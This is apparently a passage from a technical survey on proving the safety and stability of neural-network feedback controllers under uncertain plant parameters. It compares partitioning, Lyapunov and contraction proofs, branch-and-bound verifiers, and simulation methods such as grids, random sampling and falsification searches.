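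For a linear family with constant parameters, finitely many pieces are always enough if every plant is stable. Each plant has a quadratic Lyapunov function that also works for all sufficiently similar plants, so it covers a neighbourhood of that plant's parameter value. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole range. The number of pieces can be very large, and in some cases must be, because the problem is NP-hard.

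Topcu, Packard and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Region-of-Attraction Estimation*, apply this idea to nonlinear plants whose equations are polynomials in the state. They look for the largest region from which every plant in the range settles at the equilibrium. In one example, they cannot certify any region with a single Lyapunov function for the whole range, or after the first few cuts, but they can after further cuts. They leave open how fine the partition must be in general. For plants of degree three, they prove that if the linearised plants within each piece share a quadratic Lyapunov function, the paper's conditions for certifying a region have a solution.

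Their method also handles parameters that enter the plant nonlinearly, by covering the possible coefficients with a polytope and recomputing it after every cut. For the pendulum with a rod between 0.5 and 1 m, the rectangle that covers the coefficients 1/l and 1/l² has an area of 3. Cutting the range of 1/l into n equal parts gives n smaller rectangles with a total area of 3/n. As n grows, the rectangles therefore cover less of the area where the coefficients match no possible rod length.

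When each piece has its own Lyapunov function, each also has its own certified region. A starting state is certified for the whole parameter range only if it lies in all of these regions. *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (2016) describes this intersection as the usual robust estimate. A run that starts in the intersection may later leave it, but it stays in the region for its value of θ. A safety proof must therefore check all the regions against the avoid set, not just their intersection.

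With a neural controller, each piece of the parameter range must be checked from every state. One way is to run the vertex checks of the previous section on each piece. Another is to compute an upper bound on the change in V over boxes that contain both states and parameters, and to split any box where the bound is not negative. The second approach does not require a convex V or affine dependence on θ, but it has to split more dimensions.

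*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) splits boxes of states in this way while training the network. At the end of training, up to 6 per cent of the boxes can remain unverified, and a final verification run must split them further.

Splitting never finishes right next to the equilibrium, because V does not change at the equilibrium itself and the margin there is zero, as in the loop exactly at its limit. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* therefore excludes a small region around the origin from its checks. For stability, a check outside such a region shows only that every run reaches the region. Proving that the runs settle at the equilibrium takes a separate argument, for instance from the linearised loop.

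### When the equilibrium moves

Topcu and colleagues assume that the equilibrium stays at the origin for every parameter value. In many neural loops the equilibrium moves with θ, and then even a small piece of the parameter range has no common Lyapunov function of x.

If a formula gives the equilibrium x*(θ), the engineer can use the deviation x − x*(θ) as the new state. *Identifying Parameter Space for Robust Stability in Nonlinear Networks* (2019) points out that the usual Lyapunov argument then applies. The single-neuron water-tank loop, x(t+1) = x(t) + θ − 3·tanh(x(t)), has such a formula, because its equilibrium satisfies tanh(x*) = θ/3. Larger networks usually have no such formula.

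The earlier contraction argument, which compares two runs of the same plant, needs no such formula. For example, one piece of the water tank's range runs from θ = 1.95 to θ = 2. For every θ in this piece, a level that starts between 0.70 and 0.89 stays in that interval, where the slope of the map from one level to the next lies between −0.91 and −0.48. The distance between two runs with the same θ therefore shrinks by at least 9 per cent per step, so all runs with that θ converge to the same equilibrium. The equilibrium moves from 0.775 to 0.805 across the piece, but the proof does not use these values. The full range still fails because the loop is unstable at θ = 0, the midpoint of the range.

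In continuous time, Aylward and colleagues turn a contraction proof into a Lyapunov function. They use V(x) = f(x)ᵀM(x)f(x), where f(x) is the rate of change of the state and the matrix M(x) defines the length that shrinks. V measures the state's speed rather than its distance from the equilibrium, so it is zero at the equilibrium wherever that lies.

Checking contraction for a neural loop requires bounds on the network's slopes as well as on its output. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) computes an interval for every slope over a region of states. It then replaces the infinitely many conditions in that region with one eigenvalue calculation for a Metzler matrix. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains the controller and the definition of length together. It also keeps the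 dependencies between terms of the contraction condition, since treating them as independent would loosen the bounds.

None of these methods can prove that the state settles if θ keeps changing. According to *Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020), when the equilibrium is not at the origin and the parameters keep varying, only weaker properties may hold, such as the state remaining bounded.

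## How many pieces does splitting need, and what has been verified?

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters, so splitting is practical for a few parameters, or for more if each needs only one or two cuts. Of the proofs described below that split plant parameters, the largest covers eleven uncertain coefficients, with a small network and ranges of only ±2 per cent. The standard benchmarks for neural loops have no uncertain plant parameters.

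### The cost of a grid

Cutting each of p parameter ranges into k equal parts gives k^p boxes. With six parameters and ten parts each, that is a million boxes, whereas the full range has only 64 vertices. The number of vertices also grows exponentially with p, but its base is always 2, while k depends on the loop.

Suppose, as before, that the enclosure's error on a box of width w is at most Cw and that the loop has a safety margin m. A parameter whose range has width W then needs about CW/m parts. Halving the margin doubles the number of parts for each parameter, so six parameters need 2^6 = 64 times as many boxes.

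The constant C depends on how sensitive the loop is to θ and on how loose the enclosure is. In the two-step loop, the error of interval arithmetic was at most 1.6w. If θ² entered the state with a factor of ten, the error could be ten times as large. An enclosure that bounds each neuron separately has a larger C for the same loop, so it needed six boxes instead of three to prove the limit of 1.5.

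The error of some enclosures shrinks faster than the box. On a box where no neuron switches, a Taylor model of degree one has an error of w²/4 in the two-step loop. Reducing this error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many parts per parameter, whereas interval arithmetic needs 100 times as many. For six parameters, the number of boxes grows by a factor of a million instead of a trillion. The advantage disappears on boxes where a neuron switches, because affine bounds on a ReLU have an error proportional to the box's width.

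These figures assume boxes of equal size, but the algorithm cuts only the boxes that fail. If the limit in the two-step loop is 1.26, the margin is 0.01. Repeated halving with interval arithmetic then proves that the loop stays within the limit using seven boxes, the narrowest covering 1/64 of the range. Cutting the whole range that finely would give 64 boxes. The saving is smaller when the loop comes close to its limit over much of the range.

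The exponential growth applies to everything the method splits, including states and sensor readings. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues study an aircraft that steers along a runway using a 128-pixel camera image. Splitting the range of every pixel would produce too many pieces to check, so they train a second network to generate the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two further variables that capture differences between images. The combined network has four inputs, few enough to split. The guarantee covers only the images that the second network can generate.

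### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to halve the longest side of the box. This eventually shrinks every side, but it compares widths in different units. The car's mass has a range of 400 kg and its friction coefficient a range of 20 N·s/m, so the rule would cut the mass five times before it cut the friction. Yet near the middle of the rectangle, varying either parameter over its range changes the distance that the car coasts from 10 m/s by about 80 m.

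A better rule estimates how much each cut would improve the bound. This takes little computation with linear bounds, because they already contain a coefficient for each parameter. Multiplying a parameter's coefficient by the width of its range gives its contribution to the variation of the bound. The rule then cuts the range of the parameter with the largest contribution.

A cut can also fix a neuron as active in one piece and inactive in the other. In the two-step loop, this is the same as cutting the parameter range at a kink, since x(1) = θ and the middle neuron switches at θ = 0.5. With several parameters, the boundary where a neuron switches can be slanted or curved. A neuron cut follows this boundary exactly, whereas boxes can only approximate it. But N undecided neurons at each of T steps allow up to 2^(NT) combinations, so neuron cuts can also produce too many pieces.

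Akinwande and colleagues explain that an ordinary CROWN calculation bounds each neuron independently, so it cannot carry the effect of such a cut to other neurons. An extension, β-CROWN, adds the condition "this neuron is active" to the calculation with a non-negative multiplier. Every value of the multiplier gives a sound bound, and the tool searches for the tightest.

The set of states can also be split at different times. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) splits it again at every time step, whereas earlier methods split it only at the start. It bounds the network on each piece and splits those pieces further to integrate the plant's equations. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) bases its splits on how fast the loop's trajectories approach one another.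 The choice of when to split is simpler for a constant plant parameter, because splitting its range once at the start narrows it for every later step.

### Parameters that need no cuts

If raising a parameter can only increase the quantity being checked, the parameter's worst value is the upper end of its range. The method can fix the parameter there instead of splitting its range. For example, the car's coasting distance rises with mass and falls with friction, so the heavy car with low friction coasts furthest, at 300 m, and the calculation needs no boxes.

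With a neural controller, the engineer has to prove that the parameter's effect on the checked quantity is monotone. One way is to compute bounds on the derivative of that quantity with respect to the parameter over the whole box. If both bounds are positive or both are negative, the method can fix the parameter at one end of its range for that box.

In the two-step loop, the derivative of x(2) is 2θ plus the slope of the network's output. This slope is 0 up to θ = 0.3, then 5 up to 0.5, then −5 up to 0.7, then 0 again. The derivative is therefore positive up to 0.5, negative from 0.5 to 0.7 and positive above that. Cutting the range at the kinks gives four boxes, and the derivative keeps the same sign within each, so checking their endpoints gives the exact maximum of 1.25. This also proves that x(2) never exceeds a limit of exactly 1.25. With interval bounds alone, the splitting needed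 to prove this would never end.

If four of six parameters have a proven monotone effect, splitting each of the other two into ten parts gives 100 boxes instead of a million. Monotonicity is harder to prove over a long run, because the derivative depends on the network's slope at every step and its enclosure also loosens. The proof may succeed only on boxes that are already small. The direction of the effect also depends on the requirement. More friction makes an upper speed limit easier to meet and a lower one harder, so the two limits must be checked at opposite ends of the friction range.

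### CLIPPER on the 2025 benchmarks

The branch-and-bound tool CLIPPER treats all T steps of the loop as one computation. It encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between two affine functions and adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds. It can cut the ranges of states and of neurons' inputs, and it uses the gradient of the bound to choose which to cut. After a cut at an intermediate step, it recomputes the bounds on the remaining steps separately for each piece.

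Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve instances from ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for verification tools, and compared it with five other tools. They converted the plants from continuous time to discrete steps, so the results do not cover what happens between steps. The requirement holds in eight instances, and CLIPPER verified six of them.

| Instance | State variables | Steps | Neurons in hidden layers | CLIPPER (s) | Fastest other tool (s) |
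|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | not verified | not verified |
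| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | not verified | not verified |

In the other four instances, the requirement appears to fail because sampled runs violate it. For these, a tool only had to compute an enclosure of the reachable sets, and CLIPPER did so for all four. In total, CLIPPER solved ten of the twelve instances, CORA solved eight, immrax solved seven, and the other three tools solved four each. CLIPPER solved every instance that any other tool solved.

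CORA gave the tightest result, meaning the smallest final set, in six instances, and CLIPPER did in two. CLIPPER stores the reachable set at each step as a box, which fits poorly when the set rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns. It can make up for this with more cuts, but they take time. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is likely why CORA did better on the unicycle and navigation instances.

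The number of neurons does not explain the run times. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, about four times as many as the navigation networks, but CLIPPER took less time on it. The two navigation networks are the same size and control the same plant, but adversarial training of the second cut the verification time by a factor of 8 for CLIPPER and 36 for CORA.

CLIPPER did not cut a neuron's range in any of these instances. In its first pass over the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons could switch within the computed bounds. Most of the looseness came from the plant's nonlinear functions, so cutting the state helped more.

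On two instances, the team also compared cutting the state at any step with cutting only the set of starting states. Both methods stopped at 96 pieces.

| Instance | Cuts | Volume of final set | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | at any step | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 |
| Unicycle | only at the start | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.1 |
| Attitude control | at any step | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 |
| Attitude control | only at the start | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 |

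The smaller sets took 25 and 15 per cent longer to compute.

In all twelve instances, every plant parameter, such as mass, length or drag coefficient, has a fixed value. The starting state is uncertain, often only within a narrow range, and the unicycle also has a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. The results therefore measure how well the tools handle uncertain starting states. An uncertain friction coefficient could be added as an extra state variable, which would give the tools one more dimension to split. An uncertain mass would be harder to add to CLIPPER, because its problem format multiplies the control input by a fixed matrix.

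Larger networks are still difficult to verify. Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that uses a convolutional network to process images. An earlier study had divided the plane of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, partly with an argument about the car's minimum braking that does not involve the network. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre GPU. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 cells to need neuron cuts as well.

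### Loops with uncertain plant parameters

The clearest examples of proofs that split plant parameters are for a segway, an unstable two-wheeled vehicle. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained a neural controller to keep the segway inside an ellipsoid of safe states when every plant parameter could be off by 2 per cent. Their proof covers the ellipsoid's boundary with small boxes of states and parameters, and uses CROWN to bound the rate at which a Lyapunov function changes in each box. If the function cannot rise anywhere on the boundary, no trajectory can leave, so the proof does not need to cover the interior or follow trajectories over time.

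Their experiments also show that a proof for the nominal plant can guarantee little about plants with slightly different parameters. One controller was certified for the nominal parameters and stayed in the safe set from all 1,000 starting states, which the team had chosen to be difficult. When the team searched for the worst parameters within 2 per cent of their nominal values, only 68.9 per cent of the runs stayed in the safe set. Training against such parameters raised this to 100 per cent, and the team could certify the resulting controller for the whole parameter range.

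*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) studies the same segway with a test that needs less computation. The test bounds the motion across each face of a polytope of states. If the motion points inwards on every face, no trajectory leaves the polytope. The uncertain quantities are eleven coefficients in the segway's equations, each within ±2 per cent, and they may vary independently over time. Cutting each range in two gives 2^11 = 2,048 boxes. This happens to equal the number of vertices, so the proof needs no more evaluations than a vertex check, although each evaluation bounds the motion over a whole box.

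The controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Preparing the program took 139 seconds, and training took 11.4 seconds, including the safety test after each step. The *FI-ODE* method took 2,758 seconds but certified a set about 100 times as large in volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that the *FI-ODE* set is larger because that method can change the set's shape during training, whereas they fixed theirs in advance.

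The second experiment has far more uncertain quantities. In a platoon of up to 28 vehicles, each vehicle's control input can be up to 10 per cent stronger or weaker than modelled. A box in 28 parameters has 268 million vertices, but the method certified this platoon in about 25 minutes without any reported cuts. Each uncertain factor appears only once, in the acceleration of one vehicle, so replacing it with an interval adds little looseness. The structure of the plant can therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

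More recent work tends to avoid splitting plant parameters. For example, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* covers a pendulum's uncertain gain with a larger family of disturbances. The initial certified region of 6.0 rad·rad/s came from α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool based on CROWN, while an LMI certified only 0.80 rad·rad/s.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) similarly uses branch and bound on a GPU to verify Lyapunov functions under disturbances whose size is limited by a function of the state. Some parameter errors can be treated as disturbances of this kind. For example, if a car's friction coefficient is off by at most 10 N·s/m, the force is off by at most 10 times the speed. The parameter's range then doesn't need to be split, but the proof must cover every disturbance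 within that limit.

*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) lets both the controller and the Lyapunov function depend on the plant's parameters, and applies this to a pendulum and a quadrotor. All its simulated runs settled at the equilibrium, but this does not prove that every run would.

Other recent proofs split only the state. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* does this to prove contraction over large regions of the state space. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) considers plants with fixed parameters. It uses mixed-integer programming to verify controllers with 177 weights together with Lyapunov networks of 321 to 342 weights, first certifying a small region and then extending it outwards ring by ring.

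### How many parameters are within reach

A million boxes is enough to split the ranges of 20 parameters into two parts each, six into ten parts each, or three into 100 parts each. Whether a method can process a million boxes in practice depends on what it has to compute for each one.

Checking the pieces can take seconds for a one-step condition and a small network. Harapanahalli and Coogan's training run bounded the motion on 2,048 boxes at each of 595 steps, a total of 1.2 million boxes in 11.4 seconds on one GPU. About ten parameters are therefore realistic if cutting each parameter's range once is enough, as it was for the segway's narrow ranges.

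Following the loop over many steps takes far longer. In the comparison at 96 pieces, CLIPPER needed about 1.1 seconds per piece for the unicycle and 27 seconds for attitude control, on a workstation with a consumer GPU. An hour is therefore enough for about 3,200 pieces for the unicycle and 130 for attitude control. If each parameter range had to be split into five parts, this would cover five parameters for the unicycle and three for attitude control, leaving no time to split the states. These are rough extrapolations, since neither loop had uncertain parameters, but they suggest a practical limit of a few parameters for runs of 30 to 50 steps.

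Network size is less of a limit. The time to compute one set of bounds does not grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and CLIPPER verified a loop with 500 neurons. But the segway and platoon controllers have fewer than 100 neurons in their hidden layers, so there is little evidence on large networks combined with many uncertain parameters.

Faster hardware helps most when each parameter's range needs to be split into only a few parts. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle about ten more parameters if each range is split into two parts, but only three more if each is split into ten.

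## What can simulations at vertices, grids and random points establish?

When splitting takes too long, engineers use simulation. A run that violates the requirement proves that the loop is unsafe at that parameter value, but passing runs don't rule out violations between the tested values without further information, such as a limit on how fast the checked quantity can change as the parameter varies. Random sampling gives a statistical guarantee, but it can miss a small failing region.

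### One run at a time

A failing run is a real counterexample, whereas an enclosure can overlap the avoid set even if no run enters it. This applies only to requirements that a finite run can break, such as a speed limit. A run that has not settled after 100 steps does not prove instability, because it may settle later.

A passing run covers one value of θ and one starting state. If the loop can start from many states or receive many input signals, each value of θ needs its own search. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) therefore uses two nested searches. The outer search chooses the system's parameters, and the inner search looks for the behaviour that comes closest to a violation at those values. According to the paper, the inner search may not reliably find that behaviour, so an unsafe parameter value can look safe.

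If the loop passes at a tested θ with some margin, it also passes at nearby values, because the state depends continuously on θ. To know how far this extends, the engineer needs a bound on how fast the state changes with θ.

### Grids need a limit on the slope

Suppose that the checked quantity changes by at most L per unit of θ. If a grid includes both ends of the range and has spacing h, every θ lies within h/2 of a grid point. The quantity therefore never exceeds

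(largest value on the grid) + Lh/2.

For x(2) in the two-step loop, L is 6. Nine evenly spaced simulations from θ = 0.2 to 0.8 are 0.075 apart, and the largest result is 1.25, at θ = 0.5. Therefore x(2) is at most 1.25 + 6 × 0.075/2 = 1.475 across the range, which proves a limit of 1.5. Proving a limit of 1.3 takes 37 runs on an evenly spaced grid that includes θ = 0.5. The two vertices alone are 0.6 apart and prove only that x(2) stays below 2.44.

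With several parameters, each has its own slope limit L_i and grid spacing h_i, and the errors L_ih_i/2 add up. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as does the number of boxes when the parameter range is split.

Valid values of L are hard to get for a network over a long run. Let s(t) be the derivative of x(t) with respect to θ. Differentiating x(t+1) = θx(t) + π(x(t)) gives

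s(t+1) = (θ + π′(x(t)))·s(t) + x(t).

Without knowing which states occur, the engineer has to assume that the network is at its steepest at every step. In the two-step loop, the bracket can reach 0.8 + 5 = 5.8, and the state never exceeds 1.4. The resulting bound on s is 6.6 after two steps, close to the true value of 6, but it grows to 40 after three steps and about 8.8 million after ten. Reducing the grid error to 0.25 at step ten would then take more than ten million simulations. Most runs are far less sensitive, but proving this requires bounds on the states that each run visits, and computing those bounds requires the enclosures that the grid was meant to avoid.

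Estimating L from the simulations is not sound, because they can miss steep changes between the simulated points. In the earlier example, a bump 0.0005 wide fits between two of the 1,001 grid points. The slopes between neighbouring results never exceed 1.6, but the sides of the bump have a slope of about 4,000.

Some quantities have no valid L. For example, the larger eigenvalue of the averaged linear plants is 0.5 + 2√(λ(1 − λ)), where λ is the weight on the first plant. Its graph is infinitely steep at both vertices, so the formula cannot bound it however fine the grid is.

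### Random samples bound the failing share

Random sampling needs no slope limit. Suppose that a share ε of the range fails. Each independent sample then passes with probability 1 − ε, and all N samples pass with probability (1 − ε)^N. This is at most β if

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, N is 1,375. If 1,375 random runs all pass, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that less than 1 per cent of the range fails. This confidence means that if 1 per cent or more of the range did fail, all 1,375 runs would pass at most once in a million tests.

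Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived explicit sample sizes for robustness problems in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* and showed that they are much smaller than classical results. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, so 1,375 runs are enough for three parameters or three hundred. Lowering β to 10⁻¹² for higher confidence only doubles the number of runs. Reducing the failing share to ε = 0.001, with β unchanged, takes 13,809 runs.

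The guarantee allows a small part of the range to fail. In the two-step loop with a limit of 1, about 18 per cent of the range fails, and 20 random runs have a 98 per cent chance of finding a failure. The bump between the grid points causes a violation on only 0.03 per cent of the range. A test with 1,375 random runs would miss it about two times in three, and its conclusion that less than 1 per cent of the range fails would still be correct.

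The meaning of "share of the range" also depends on how the engineer draws the samples. With uniform sampling, it means share of volume. Suppose the real plants in the two-step example all have θ between 0.46 and 0.54. They would all violate the limit of 1, although 82 per cent of the range is safe. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu define two worst-case criteria for choosing a reasonable distribution when the true one is unknown, and study the uniform distribution under them.

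In many dimensions, uniform samples almost never land near a corner. If a loop fails only when each of ten parameters is in the top fifth of its range, about one in ten million samples will fail. Random testing will almost certainly miss this failure, while testing all 1,024 vertices is certain to find it.

### Searching for the worst parameter

Unlike a grid or random sampling, a worst-case search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next parameter value. An optimisation algorithm tries to minimise a number that measures how close each run came to a violation, such as the limit minus the highest value the state reached. If this number becomes negative, the search has found a counterexample.

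A local search moves from its starting point in whichever direction makes the result worse. In the two-step loop, a search that starts anywhere below θ = 0.7 climbs to the peak at 0.5. One that starts above 0.7 climbs to the vertex at 0.8 and stops with x(2) = 0.64. Global methods reduce the risk of missing the worst case by keeping many candidates at once or by sometimes accepting a step towards a milder result. Genetic algorithms recombine the worst parameter sets found so far, and simulated annealing accepts fewer steps towards milder results as it goes on. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the past runs and uses it to pick the next one. None of these methods can prove that it has found the worst case.

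### Evidence from flight control clearance

Before a new aircraft flies, its manufacturer must show that the flight control system works for all expected masses, centres of gravity and aerodynamic errors. According to Bates, Mannchen and colleagues in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, the European industry tested every combination of extreme parameter values at each point on a grid of flight conditions. Bates and colleagues point out that these tests may miss the worst combination.

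They compared this practice with µ-analysis on a model of the Harrier, a jet that can hover, for five uncertain parameters and seven flight conditions. µ-analysis computes bounds on how large the parameter errors can get before the loop loses stability or a required margin, and it can find a bad combination anywhere in the box.

The vertex test and µ-analysis gave almost identical results for the eigenvalues of the closed loop. For the stability margin, which measures how much extra gain and delay the loop tolerates, the worst case was away from the vertices in three of the seven conditions, and the vertex test overestimated the margin in all three. In one of them, with each parameter scaled to run from −1 to 1, the worst case found by µ-analysis had the three aerodynamic coefficients at 0.98 or above, but the moment of inertia at 0.09 and the centre of gravity at 0.14. The vertex test had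 put these last two at −1 and 1. Their positions mattered because they were the third and second most influential of the five parameters.

The Harrier's controller was a classical design and the analysis used linearised models, so this kind of error can occur without a neural network. With more than eight uncertainties, µ-analysis was also faster than testing the vertices. However, engineers usually compute µ at a finite set of frequencies, which can miss narrow peaks caused by airframe vibrations between those frequencies.

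In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén ran a similar comparison with full nonlinear simulations. They looked for the highest angle of attack a generic fighter reaches during a demanding 15-second manoeuvre. Speed, altitude and five model errors could vary. The traditional method tested a grid of speeds and altitudes with the errors set to extreme values.

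| Method | Simulations | Highest angle of attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with extreme values | 2,160 | 30.1° |
| Genetic algorithm | 737 | 33.3° |
| Simulated annealing | 392 | 33.2° |

The genetic algorithm found a worst case with all five model errors at the same extremes as in the grid test, so the vertex assumption was right for those errors. The grid test missed this case because the speed and altitude both lay between grid values.

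With 14 model errors instead of five, simulated annealing reached 38.0° in 716 simulations. Forssell and Hydén did not attempt the grid, which would have combined all 16,384 vertices with their 30 flight conditions and taken about 113 days at the earlier 20 seconds per run. In the annealing result, some model errors lie well inside their ranges, including one at a tenth of its limit. This is weak evidence that the worst case lies away from the vertices, because a search can leave a parameter almost anywhere in its range if that parameter has little effect.

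### Evidence from tests that try corners first

Research on falsification, the automated search for inputs that break a requirement, provides larger samples. *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method* (Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues, 2022) compares testing only corners, testing only uniformly random points, and a hybrid that alternates between the two, with up to 1,000 simulations per test. Random points broke more of the benchmark requirements than corners did, but where corner testing worked, it needed far fewer simulations. The hybrid broke more requirements than either.

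In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues ran the hybrid test 20 times on each of 62 benchmark cases. The test found a failure in every run for 48 cases, in some runs for three and in none for 11. In 29 of the 48, it needed an average of five simulations or fewer. One artificial system fails only near a corner, and its slopes mislead most optimisers. The hybrid test found a failure in every run on this system, while one version of Bayesian optimisation found none in 20 runs at the hardest setting.

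These figures probably overstate how well a vertex check would work for uncertain plants. Most of the benchmark parameters describe input signals such as throttle and brake, and full throttle is an obvious way to exceed a speed limit. A failure at a vertex also shows only that the failing region includes that vertex, and the worst case may lie elsewhere.

Four of the difficult cases had few enough parameters for the hybrid to test every corner. All the corners passed, but the system could still fail. The last two columns give the share of the 20 attempts that found a failure.

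| System | Parameters | Corners | Hybrid test | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural position controller | 3 | 8 | 0% | 45% |
| Signal modulator | 4 | 16 | 0% | 100% |
| F-16 collision avoidance | 3 | 8 | 5% | 85% |
| Chasing cars | 8 | 256 | 0% | 80% |

The first row is a neural feedback loop whose three parameters are successive target positions, not properties of the plant. After the eight corners, the 20 attempts tested almost 20,000 random points without a failure. By the formula above, the failing share is below 0.07 per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. A line search still found failures in nine of its 20 attempts. Ramezani and colleagues report that the failing region is small and close to the boundary, with at least some parameters at an end of their range. Such a failure can lie on an edge or face of the box, away from every corner.

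A second neural loop, which controls the pressure in a steam condenser, passed every test the team tried, including all the search methods. Two earlier studies had already found violations of the same requirement, one with a method that uses more than simulation results and the other with pulsed inputs. A good optimiser's failure to find a violation therefore does not prove that the loop meets the requirement either.

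### A vertex test as a first screen

Testing vertices first takes few simulations when there are few parameters, and it sometimes finds a failure at once. It also reaches extreme combinations that random samples miss. But the number of vertices grows quickly with the number of parameters, and 11 parameters already have 2,048 vertices, more than the 1,375 random runs that support a statistical guarantee.

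A pass at the vertices is more reassuring when a larger share of failing loops fail at a vertex. Suppose one design in five fails somewhere in its parameter range. If nine in ten of these also fail at a vertex, a pass lowers the chance of failure somewhere in the range from 20 to 2.4 per cent. If only half do, a pass lowers it to 11 per cent. Nobody has measured this proportion for neural loops with uncertain plants, and it is probably lower when the parameter moves the equilibrium to another part of the network.

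A vertex test becomes less informative when an engineer reuses it to tune the controller. Adjusting the controller until every vertex passes removes the failures there but may leave others inside the range. The final pass is then weak evidence about the rest of the range, so the engineer needs new random samples or a search that did not influence the design.
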